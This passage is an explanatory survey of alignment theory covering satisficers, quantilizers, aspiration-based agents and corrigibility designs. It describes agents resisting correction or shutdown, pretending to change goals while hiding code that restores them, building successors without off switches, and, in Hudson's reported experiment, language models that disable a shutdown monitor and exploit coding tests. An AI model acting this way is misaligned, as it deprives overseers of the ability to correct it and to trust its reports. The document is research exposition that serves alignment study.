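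| Option | Sharp objective | Graded objective |
|---|---|---|
| A 30.05 mm clip for certain | 0 | 0.95 |
| A 30.5 mm clip for certain | 0 | 0.5 |
| A 10% chance of an exact clip, otherwise none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A 96% chance of an exact clip, otherwise none | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the sharp satisficer accepts only the last option, while the graded one also accepts the 30.05 mm clip. If the threshold is lowered to 0.05, the sharp satisficer also accepts a 10% chance of an exact clip, but it still rejects the 30.05 mm clip. It accepts that clip only at a threshold of 0, where it accepts everything, including no clip at all.

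An agent that satisfices therefore demands less certainty, but it is no more tolerant of inexact results. That tolerance has to come from the objective. With a graded objective and a threshold of 0.9, the agent accepts any clip within 0.1 mm of the target, as it would with a band, but it also accepts some gambles that include a small chance of no clip.

When utility has no upper limit, an agent that applies the threshold to expected utility can accept a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing. A reader of Armstrong's essay on satisficers considered an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips. It would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ clips, because the expected number is ten. A maximiser whose utility stops rising at nine clips would reject that gamble and make nine.

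### Whether satisficers become maximisers

Armstrong's essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may be as dangerous as a maximiser. The argument runs as follows:

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So a world containing an agent that maximises U has at least as high an expected U as a world where that agent satisfices U, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser.
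2. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the strategy.
3. When the strategy is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, turning into a maximiser is the easier route.
4. So designers should expect satisficers to take this route unless something reliably rules it out.

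One reader asked why an agent that is already satisfied would become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that becoming one would meet the agent's threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. Another reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which staying a satisficer falls short. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can turn them down to get ten.

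Sally knows that, as a satisficer, she'll take the nine, so her expected result is (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser, she would take the ten, so her expected result would be (8 + 10)/2, or 9, which meets the threshold. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin toss.

This happens because Sally applies the threshold again at every step. If she chose a complete plan at the start, she could pick "turn down the nine" and follow it without rewriting anything. She would act like a maximiser in this game but, as noted in the thread, she could still use her original tie-breaking rule to choose between plans when several reach the threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, she wouldn't need to change her code or her plan.

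Some readers thought the problem came from keeping the threshold outside the utility function. If utility stops rising at nine clips, then nine is as good as ten and Sally gains nothing by changing. Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was about words. He is right about the label, but the two agents behave differently. The bounded maximiser keeps counting its clips to reduce any remaining doubt, while the satisficer stops once its expected utility is high enough.

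The essay's title is stronger than its argument supports. A satisficer has no preference among acceptable options, so the argument shows only that its rule often permits it to become a maximiser and sometimes requires it. Whether it does so depends on how it breaks ties and which options it considers first. Armstrong's 2015 follow-up, listed on LessWrong's *Satisficer* page, is titled *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*.

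A satisficer that is banned from modifying itself could still build a separate maximiser. One reader added that even a self-copying clip factory that maximises nothing could be very dangerous. Another said that a helper built by the satisficer might keep working after the satisficer had what it wanted. However, a satisficer might make modest requests that people are likely to grant instead of taking over the world, because a takeover would provoke opposition.

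Adding a rule that expected utility must never fall below the threshold doesn't solve this. Armstrong said he had tried to design a satisficer that keeps satisficing and couldn't get it to work. Once the agent reached its threshold, it could follow the rule by blinding itself or switching itself off, since it would then receive no new information that might lower its estimate.

*Other-izing*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes finding an alternative to maximising as an open problem. A realistic agent can't literally maximise because it can't compute the expected utility of every possible action. It needs a rule that works with limited computing power and is reflectively stable, meaning that an agent using the rule would choose to keep using it. The entry lists satisficing among the existing rules that are unsatisfactory.

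### Satisficers and power

A satisficer can also cause trouble while remaining a satisficer. Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking covers satisficers as well as maximisers, and its formal results appear in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). His satisficer chooses with equal probability among all the options that reach its threshold.

Suppose the agent can bring about four outcomes. One follows if it accepts being shut down, and the other three require it to keep running. Exactly one of the four, which could be any of them, has utility 1. The others have utility 0, and the threshold is 1. In three of the four possible cases, the agent has to keep running to reach the outcome with utility 1.

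Making the objective easier to satisfy doesn't change the chance that the agent accepts shutdown. If two of the four outcomes have a utility of 1, there are six ways to choose them. In three of the six, shutdown is acceptable and the agent accepts it half the time. In the other three, the agent always keeps running. Averaged over all six, the chance that it accepts shutdown is one in four, as before.

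The general result is that if the outcomes that need power contain n separate copies of the set of outcomes that don't, then at least n times as many ways to shuffle utilities among outcomes make a satisficer favour power as make it favour the alternative. The proof relies on the agent being easy to redirect, a property Turner calls retargetability. If another outcome is given the utility that shutdown had, the agent will pick that outcome as readily as it would have picked shutdown.

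The theorem counts possible utility functions, so it doesn't show how often designers or training processes will produce the dangerous ones. A designer who gives shutdown a utility above the threshold has already avoided most of the bad cases. The result also assumes that the agent treats options with equal expected utility alike. It wouldn't apply to a satisficer that considers doing nothing first and does nothing if that is good enough, because such an agent favours some actions for reasons other than their utility.

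### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer favours actions that are ordinary. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem with a maximiser told to win money on the stock market. Its utility function mentions only the money, so it has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with the same utility function chooses in four steps:

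1. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each available action a probability, for example how likely a person would be to take it.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a total base probability of q.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions the base distribution allows. For values in between, its behaviour falls between a person's and a maximiser's.

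The safety guarantee follows from the last step. Picking from a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/q. So if c(a) is any cost that is never negative, and Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

With q = 0.01 and an expected base cost of one in a million, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if all the costly actions are among the top 1%. If cost is unrelated to expected utility, the quantilizer's expected cost is no higher than the base distribution's.

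The designer doesn't have to know which harms the utility function leaves out. A function that omits market crashes, for example, is acceptable if ordinary trading very rarely causes them. Ryan Carey writes in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Carey also restates Taylor's proof that no other rule offers a better guarantee of this kind. If a rule makes some action a thousand times more likely than the base distribution does, all the hidden harm might come from that action. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then maximising doesn't avoid this, because the agent still settles on a single action. Once the designer limits how much more likely any action may become, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility by putting as much probability as allowed on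 the best actions.

A simple way to get the same protection is to draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the best. No action is then more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

### A quantilizer with a sharp objective

Suppose each action produces a clip of known length, and that 0.1% of base actions give an exact clip, 10% give a near miss, and the rest give something much further off. A 1% quantilizer keeps the exact hits, which fill a tenth of its quota. Every other action has a utility of 0, so the quantilizer fills the remaining nine tenths from all of these actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

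| Result | Base distribution | 1% quantilizer, sharp objective | 1% quantilizer, graded objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact clip | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Near miss | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| Further off | 89.9% | 81% | 0% |

Both quantilizers hit the target 10% of the time. The graded one's misses are all near misses, because these rank just below exact hits. The sharp one makes near misses slightly less often than the base distribution does, because exact hits take up some of the probability.

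The sharp quantilizer does better when the results of its actions are uncertain. Setting up a machine carefully might give an 8% chance of an exact clip, and setting it up carelessly a 0.1% chance. The quantilizer will prefer the careful method, and when that method fails, the clip will probably still be close. These near misses are a by-product of trying to make an exact clip, so they disappear if some reckless method has a better chance of making one.

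A sharp objective also makes the choice of q unusually important. Let k be the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, in the same units as utility. As long as q is at least 0.1%, the quantilizer's hit rate is 0.001/q and its cost is at most k/q, so its expected value after costs is at least

$$\frac{0.001 - k}{q}$$

With k at one in a million, this guarantee is about 0.1 when q is 1% and rises to 0.999 when q is 0.1%, because every choice is then an exact hit. Reducing q to 0.001% can't produce more hits, but it raises the limit on cost to 0.1, so the guarantee falls to 0.9. The best q equals the fraction of base actions that hit the target, which the designer may not know. If k is larger than 0.001, the guarantee is negative for every q, and imitating the base distribution is the least bad choice.

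The rarity of exact hits causes a further problem when the agent can't fully trust its measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. A maximiser may choose a state whose observed reward is high only because of an error. The paper's quantilizing agent sets a cutoff and picks at random from all the states with an observed reward above it.

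Suppose 1,000 states appear to have a reward of at least 0.9, and no more than 100 of them are errors. The agent then has at least a 90% chance of picking a state whose true reward is at least 0.9, so its expected true reward is at least 0.81. But if only ten states are good, as with a very sharp objective, and 100 bad ones also appear good, the chance falls to ten in 110, or about 9%. The method works well only when good states far outnumber errors.

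### Where the guarantee runs out

According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make a series of decisions. Suppose a plant has two valves, and a worker opens each one in 1 of every 1,000 shifts, independently of the other. The plant floods if both are open, so the base chance of a flood is one in a million. Opening a valve increases production, so it ranks in the top 1% of actions. A 1% quantilizer that decides about each valve separately opens each one 10% of the time and floods the plant 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the worker. If it chose both settings in a single decision, the chance of a flood would be at most one in 10,000.

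The guarantee covers whatever the agent treats as one choice. If the agent quantilizes n choices separately, a particular sequence can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing a whole plan at once avoids this multiplication, but people would have to supply a base distribution over whole plans, and the agent would have to search it.

Ordinary actions can also have very large effects, good or bad. Carey lists the kinds of hidden reward for which quantilizing is the right choice. If hidden effects can only be harmful, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If they can do unlimited good but only limited harm, the agent may as well maximise or imitate, depending on how large the possible losses are. If both the good and the harm can be unlimited, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

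Carey thinks that last case fits a general, autonomous AI, because what people do today may affect the far future in complicated ways. A quantilizer is more plausible for a narrower task where doing slightly better than a person is enough, the important considerations appear in either the utility function or the demonstrations, and the agent won't make unseen benefits rarer. He leaves open whether any useful task meets these conditions.

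The base distribution may be less safe than it looks, because a quantilizer based on people who pursue a bad measure will behave as they do. In the discussion of Carey's post, a reader imagined paying teachers by their students' test scores. If most teachers care about real learning, picking at random from those above a certain score will usually find a good one. Carey replied that the teachers might all exploit the test as far as they could, and then nothing would limit how much of the performance is fake.

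Turner's result also depends on the base distribution. It applies to quantilizers with a uniform base, which gives every possible outcome the same probability. If most outcomes need power, most of the probability falls on outcomes that need it. People rarely try to seize control of a factory, let alone the world, so a base distribution modelled on their behaviour gives most of its probability to other actions.

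Taylor answers Armstrong with the same preference for the ordinary. A maximiser is useful for reaching a threshold, but not for choosing at random from the top 1% of human actions. MIRI says that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser or rewriting its own code if the action is bizarre under the base distribution.

Quantilizing lowers the risk of building a maximiser by a known amount but doesn't remove it. If the base distribution gives a one in a million chance of building one, a 1% quantilizer does so with a probability of at most one in 10,000 per decision. Over 1,000 decisions at that rate, the chance of building at least one is about 10%, and one is enough for the safeguard to fail. The base chance is also much higher if the people being imitated are AI engineers, because their job is to build powerful optimisers.

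Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, but there is no standard method for building one. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a comment thread on its risk-aversion proposal, Forethought called training one an open problem.

### Aspiration-based agents

An upper limit can matter as much as a lower one, because a satisficer that aims for at least 20 paperclips may accept a million, and a quantilizer always prefers its best actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for an expected result inside a chosen set. The SatisfIA project's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* presents the general approach as giving an AI constraints to meet instead of a quantity to maximise.

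The designer first chooses one or more metrics, such as the number of clips made and the money spent. The agent does not try to increase any of them. The designer then specifies an aspiration set, which contains the acceptable combinations of expected totals. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. The set must be convex, meaning that if two combinations are acceptable, so is any average of them.

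The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. The model must have finitely many states and no way to return to an earlier one, which a clock or a countdown can ensure. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Before acting, the agent finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of metrics, whose expected totals surround a point in the aspiration set. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each state.
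2. In each state, it chooses a candidate action freely, by any criterion the designer likes, and further candidates that can pull the expected total back in each direction.
3. It gives each candidate its own smaller target, then finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average inside the aspiration set. It makes the free choice as likely as this allows.
4. It draws an action, observes what happens, works out a target for the remaining steps, and repeats.

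With a single metric, the agent chooses an action freely and randomizes between it and an action on the other side of the target, so that the average meets the target. Suppose a machine runs for two days and can make 6, 9 or 14 clips a day, and the aspiration is an expected total of exactly 20. On the first day, the agent freely chooses the setting that makes 9. Its target for the second day is then 11, which it can meet in expectation because 11 is between 6 and 14. If it again prefers the setting that makes 9, it picks that setting with 60% probability and the one that makes 14 with 40% probability. This gives an expected output of 11 for the second day and an expected total of 20.

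A wider aspiration gives the agent more freedom to choose. If the designer had accepted any expected total from 19 to 21, the second day's target would have been 10 to 12, and the agent could have used its preferred setting 80% of the time.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets the aspiration if the reference policies can reach it. The proof assumes that the model is correct. The computation at each step grows only polynomially with the number of metrics, so the method remains tractable as designers add more. They have also begun testing a version that learns from experience, and report promising preliminary results for one metric.

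The guarantee covers only the expected total, so the actual total may lie outside the set. In the example, the machine makes either 18 or 23 clips, never 20. This matters for a sharp objective. An agent whose only aspiration is an average length of 30.00 mm could toss a coin to decide between making a 29 mm clip and a 31 mm clip, and so meet its aspiration perfectly without ever making a 30.00 mm clip.

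A second metric can prevent this. If the designer also requires the expected squared error to be no more than 0.01 mm², the coin toss fails at 1 mm², while a guaranteed 30.05 mm clip passes at 0.0025 mm², provided the first aspiration allows a range of average lengths that includes 30.05 mm. Together, the two metrics work like a graded objective, and near misses pass because the designer has chosen measures of distance.

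Dima and colleagues also allow metrics that record whether an event occurs, so the aspiration becomes a range of probabilities. A designer could ask for an exact clip with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95. The agent then has no reason to raise the probability to 0.99, but under this metric a 30.05 mm clip is still the same as no clip.

### What fills the remaining freedom

An aspiration usually leaves many acceptable plans, so the agent's safety depends heavily on how it chooses among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, and avoiding states from which the agent could throw its environment into disorder, by malfunction or on purpose. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, since that would bring back the problems of maximising. Instead, the agent should be more likely to choose a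 lower-risk action, but not certain to.

An aspiration with an upper limit gives some protection against building a maximiser. Suppose the agent aims for an expected total of 20 clips and could build a machine that makes a million. The number of clips can't be negative, so the chance of making a million is at most 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. A satisficer that wants at least 20 clips has no such limit. Dima and colleagues note that even an agent that starts with only a lower limit may acquire upper limits as its targets shrink over time, so it avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer.

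This protection covers only what the metrics measure. The agent might build a powerful machine whose goal is to keep the number of clips as close to 20 as possible. That machine would meet the aspiration exactly, but it might still seize the factory to stop anybody from adding or removing a clip. To rule out such a machine, the designer would need metrics for the resources it takes or the control it gains, or a free choice that strongly favours ordinary actions.

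Self-modification raises the same difficulty. The proof assumes that the agent keeps running the algorithm until the last step. But if the model includes an action that rewrites the agent's code, and the new program would produce an acceptable expected total, the aspiration gives the agent no reason to make the change or to refuse it.

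## Making an agent accept changes to its objective

An aspiration-based agent may have no reason to make or refuse a change to its own code. A maximiser usually has a reason to refuse even a tiny change. This is a problem for designers, who may set a tolerance or threshold wrongly and notice only once the agent is running. The figures below are invented unless a source is named.

### Why a maximiser resists a small change

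Suppose the 30.00 mm controller makes 100 clips a day and expects to run for another 1,000 days. An engineer proposes changing its target to 30.05 mm. The controller judges the proposal by its current objective. If that objective counts only clips within 0.01 mm of 30.00 mm, the 100,000 clips it would make after the edit are worth nothing to it, so it loses the value of 100,000 clips by accepting. Under the graded rule from the single-paperclip example, each of those clips is worth 0.95, so the loss is equivalent to 5,000 clips.

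Let V be the value of the agent's future without the edit, with shutdown as the default of 0, and let r be the retained share of the future in which it pursues the new objective. The edit then costs the agent (1 − r)V. If resisting costs k and lowers the chance of the edit by p, a maximiser resists when

$$p(1-r)V > k$$

Suppose resisting uses up a day's production, or 100 clips, and makes the edit 10 percentage points less likely. The sharp agent gains 10,000 clips on average and the graded one gains the equivalent of 500, so both resist. If resisting uses up six days' production, only the sharp agent does. Tolerance makes an agent less willing to resist an edit, but the reason to resist disappears only if r is 1, for example when the clips the new objective would produce count at full value under the old one.

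Telling an agent what its designers really meant doesn't give it a reason to accept a change to its objective. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent maximising U may learn that its programmers intended a different function, U\*, and still have a reason to stop them from installing it, because that change scores badly by U. The agent may also have a reason to make them believe that it already pursues U\*.

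Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, so the claim allows for remedies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them now. This doesn't apply to subgoals. A controller whose final goal is to make clips will stop buying from one wire supplier when another is cheaper.

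Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. If somebody deletes one copy of the controller while another keeps making 30.00 mm clips, the controller may lose very little by its own standards, but if somebody changes the target in every copy, it loses whatever the new target fails to deliver by those original standards.

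### Which agents protect their objectives

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future in a particular way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents whose actions can also replace their own utility function or policy, and compares three ways of evaluating the result. The table applies them to the sharp controller's edit. All three agents value leaving the target alone at 100,000.

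| Agent | Judges later clips by | Expects to make | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The objective it will have then | 30.05 mm clips | 100,000 |
| Ignorant | Its current objective | 30.00 mm clips | 100,000 |
| Realistic | Its current objective | 30.05 mm clips | 0 |

The hedonistic agent accepts this edit, but it would prefer one that gave every outcome the maximum utility. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. They prove that a hedonistic agent does best by its own measure if it makes such a change. It may then act only to survive and keep receiving that utility, which could make it hard to stop.

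The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the edit will alter its behaviour, so it has no preference either way and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent expects the change in its behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function u. It values an action a that installs a new policy π′ at

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma V_u^{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

In this equation, h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight. The last term is the value, as measured by u, of letting π′ choose all later actions. In the chess example, the agent predicts that its future self would have no reason to win after a change to its utility function, so it leaves the function alone.

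Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. Its self-modifications are therefore harmless, so the designer doesn't need to penalise them, and the agent remains free to make its code faster.

This is good only if the original utility function is right. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who want to correct a mistake in it, though their formal model covers only changes the agent makes to itself. They also expect trouble if the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns more about what people want. The agent would do better by the first version of the function if it stopped learning, so it has a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that doesn't learn.

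### Building a successor

An agent can also change which objective is pursued by handing control to a successor. Suppose the 30.00 mm controller could hand its factory to a new controller that makes 110 clips a day, all 30.05 mm long. Under the graded rule, the new clips are worth 104.5 a day, compared with 100 now, so the old controller accepts the successor. Under the sharp rule, the new clips are worth nothing, so the old controller would refuse the successor even if it made a million of them a day.

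Small departures from a target can accumulate. Suppose each new controller makes 10% more clips than the last and aims 0.05 mm higher, and each judges only its immediate successor, by its own target. Each controller would then see its replacement as an improvement. After ten replacements, the factory makes about 259 clips a day at 30.50 mm, worth about 130 by the first controller's standard. After twenty, it makes about 673 clips a day at 31.00 mm, and the first controller would value none of them. A controller that foresaw this would insist on a successor with its exact target, or one that couldn't pass on further changes.

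An exact copy of the objective may be the worse result for the engineers. If they have decided 30.00 mm was a mistake, a successor with the same objective preserves the mistake and has the same reason to resist correction. It may also lack the off switch the engineers fitted to the original.

### When an agent gains by changing its own objective

Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent can sometimes do better by its current objective if it adopts a different one. Others may be able to read the agent's goals and trust it more if those goals change. Others may want it to have different goals. The agent may have a final goal about what its goals should be. Finally, part of its objective may take more storage than it is ever likely to be worth.

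*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) concentrates on how other agents can give an agent reason to change its utility function. (The strong orthogonality thesis holds that, in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal.) The paper gives three conditions that probably account for most cases: the agent expects the change to make it better off by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can observe at least part of its utility function.

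An agent can't always get the benefits of changing its objective by keeping the old one and behaving as if it had the new one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who can scan your utility function and will shoot you unless you change it. Changing only your behaviour wouldn't satisfy the villain, because the scan would still show your old values.

Their paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The maximiser rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. Suppose the change halves the number of clips it will make if it survives, but removes any chance of being switched off. If the chance of being switched off without the change is s, the change is worthwhile when s is above 50%.

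Pretending to change may be even better for the agent. If the programmers would catch the pretence with probability d and then switch the agent off, pretending is worth 1 − d of its clips and a real change is worth half, so it prefers to pretend if d is below 50%. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might also make a real change but hide a program that later restores the old objective. Other agents would expect such tricks and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

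A real change to an agent's utility function can outlast the threat that caused it. By the time the agent in the story is powerful enough to turn people into paperclips, it no longer wants to, because it judges the idea by its new utility function. An agent that starts out far stronger than everybody else has little reason to make such a change. Miller and colleagues expect that many closely matched competitors would have good reason to, and that they might all end up with almost the same utility function, one suited to winning other agents over.

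They also describe an agent that uses a near miss as a decoy. A paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who want to hurt it, so it visibly changes its utility function to count green paperclips as enormously harmful. The enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which serves its original objective because that objective counted paperclips of any colour.

A series of sensible changes can still end badly for the original objective. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared objective, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so both agree. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this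 by ruling out any later change that was worse by its original objective, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

### Compensating the agent for the change

Designers would prefer an agent that accepts correction without having to be threatened or persuaded. Such an agent is called corrigible, meaning that it is disposed to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by those responsible for it. Soares and colleagues study shutdown as the simplest kind of correction. They want a utility function that meets five criteria:

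1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility function.

Soares and colleagues reject one obvious method, penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the agent would still have an incentive to keep its objective. It would look for ways of influencing people that didn't match the designer's definition of deception. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

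A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set correctly. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 to the agent. If shutting down is worth 60, the agent would give up to 40 to prevent a shutdown that was otherwise certain. If shutting down is worth 150, it would give up to 50 to make sure somebody presses the shutdown button, and it might do something alarming to get it pressed. A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only until the value of normal operation changes, for example because the agent wins a lottery.

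Soares and colleagues therefore examine a compensating term that changes with the agent's prospects, adapted from a method by Stuart Armstrong. In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether anybody has pressed the button, and then takes an action a₂. Let U_N be its normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The combined utility function is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

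$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

Suppose an action gives an expected normal utility of 120 if nobody presses the button, and an expected shutdown utility of 5 if somebody does. Then f is 115, and the action is worth 120 either way. The agent won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the agent can't change f, so it maximizes expected U_S.

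A designer who wants to revise the objective could replace U_S with the revised version. The compensation would leave the agent indifferent to the edit beforehand, and afterward the agent would pursue 30.05 mm clips. But it would be equally indifferent to an edit that made it pursue staples. The compensation offsets the difference in value between the old and new objectives, however large, so the agent doesn't favor a new objective for being close to the old one.

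The method fails the fourth criterion. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery. Suppose a program that obeys shutdown commands gives an expected normal utility of 100 and a shutdown utility of 0. A program that ignores them is slightly quicker to write and gives 101, but its shutdown utility is −1,000 because the machines would keep running. The compensating term is 100 for the first program and 1,101 for the second, which cancels the penalty that should have discouraged the agent from ignoring shutdown commands. The agent therefore scores the options at 100 and 101 and writes the second program.

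The agent can also gain by arranging for bad news to trigger a shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a normal utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so its expected normal utility given no press is 10. Compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third criterion.

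An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might decide to do something destructive whenever things go worse than it expected, so that people press the button. Soares and colleagues think this might be solved by calculating the compensation from what would have happened without a press instead. They find the problem with successors harder, because an agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser before any press has no reason to give anything up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Telling it to preserve that behaviour above all else isn't safe either, because it might use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

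### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused

A newer construction avoids some of these incentives by changing when the agent earns its reward. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal G and builds a version that accepts updates:

1. Every action comes with a choice between refusing updates (0) and accepting them (1). Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action, the designer predicts the total future reward by the standard of G if the agent refuses updates and keeps pursuing G.
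3. The agent receives this predicted amount as soon as it selects the action, whether it has chosen to refuse or accept.
4. It receives a small bonus δ if it has chosen to accept.
5. It maximises only its present reward and gives no weight to later ones.

In symbols, the reward for taking action a with update choice i in state s is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1)$$

where Q_G(s, a₀) is the prediction from step 2, and the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses.

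In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request before it reaches its target. It can take a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour reduces that value by 1, and a request arrives half the time. With δ at 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
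| Go directly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses any request. If the designer banned refusals, the agent would take the detour. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts any request. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, even if none arrives.

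Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the designated channels. The main theorem is that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on what the agent's own goal is, and that the transformed agent can do as well by the original goal as the untransformed one would, up to the first update request. The second part assumes that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal. This assumption fails if people treat corrigible agents differently, but Hudson expects the difference to favour those agents.

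The transformed agent also allows interruptions partway through an action. Hudson proves that, when the available actions are varied enough, no goal can make an agent allow this unless it scores the agent's choices without regard to their results. That is why the agent gets its reward before the action takes effect. The prediction still covers the distant future, but the agent already has its reward by the time anyone changes its goal.

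If disabling the update channel doesn't change the agent's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid doing it. Hudson therefore recommends making any interference reduce the reward at least slightly. The predictions also assume that the agent refuses updates, so the agent earns no reward for preparing for a shutdown, for example by putting down a heavy load first. A designer who wants such preparation would have to build it into the original goal.

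Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible, and makes it larger than any difference in value between actions. Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, so it loses no value by making them corrigible. But the designer has to list the actions that create non-corrigible agents, and any action missing from the list would carry no penalty. Hudson doesn't offer a complete definition of these actions.

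Hudson tested the idea on grids and on three language models. The models received coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a warning that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal to them instead, the rate fell to 1%. The change made them accept oversight, but they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time. The experiment used instructions in a prompt, and training a model on the transformed goal might give different results.

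### Putting deference above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, discussed earlier for its bounded task reward, gives an agent five goals and ranks deference to people first. Nayebi analyses a single round in which the agent can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. The agent's deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on all five goals, and the weights are far enough apart that the lower goals cannot outweigh a higher one.

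Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for keeping the switch usable, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task, whose score ranges from −1 to 1. If the agent disables the switch and acts, its weighted deference score falls from +10 to −10, a loss of 20. The weighted scores for truthfulness, low impact and the task could rise by at most 12, 5 and 2, or 19 altogether, and disabling the switch can't improve the score for keeping it usable. The agent therefore waits, because disabling the switch and acting would lower its total score by at least 1.

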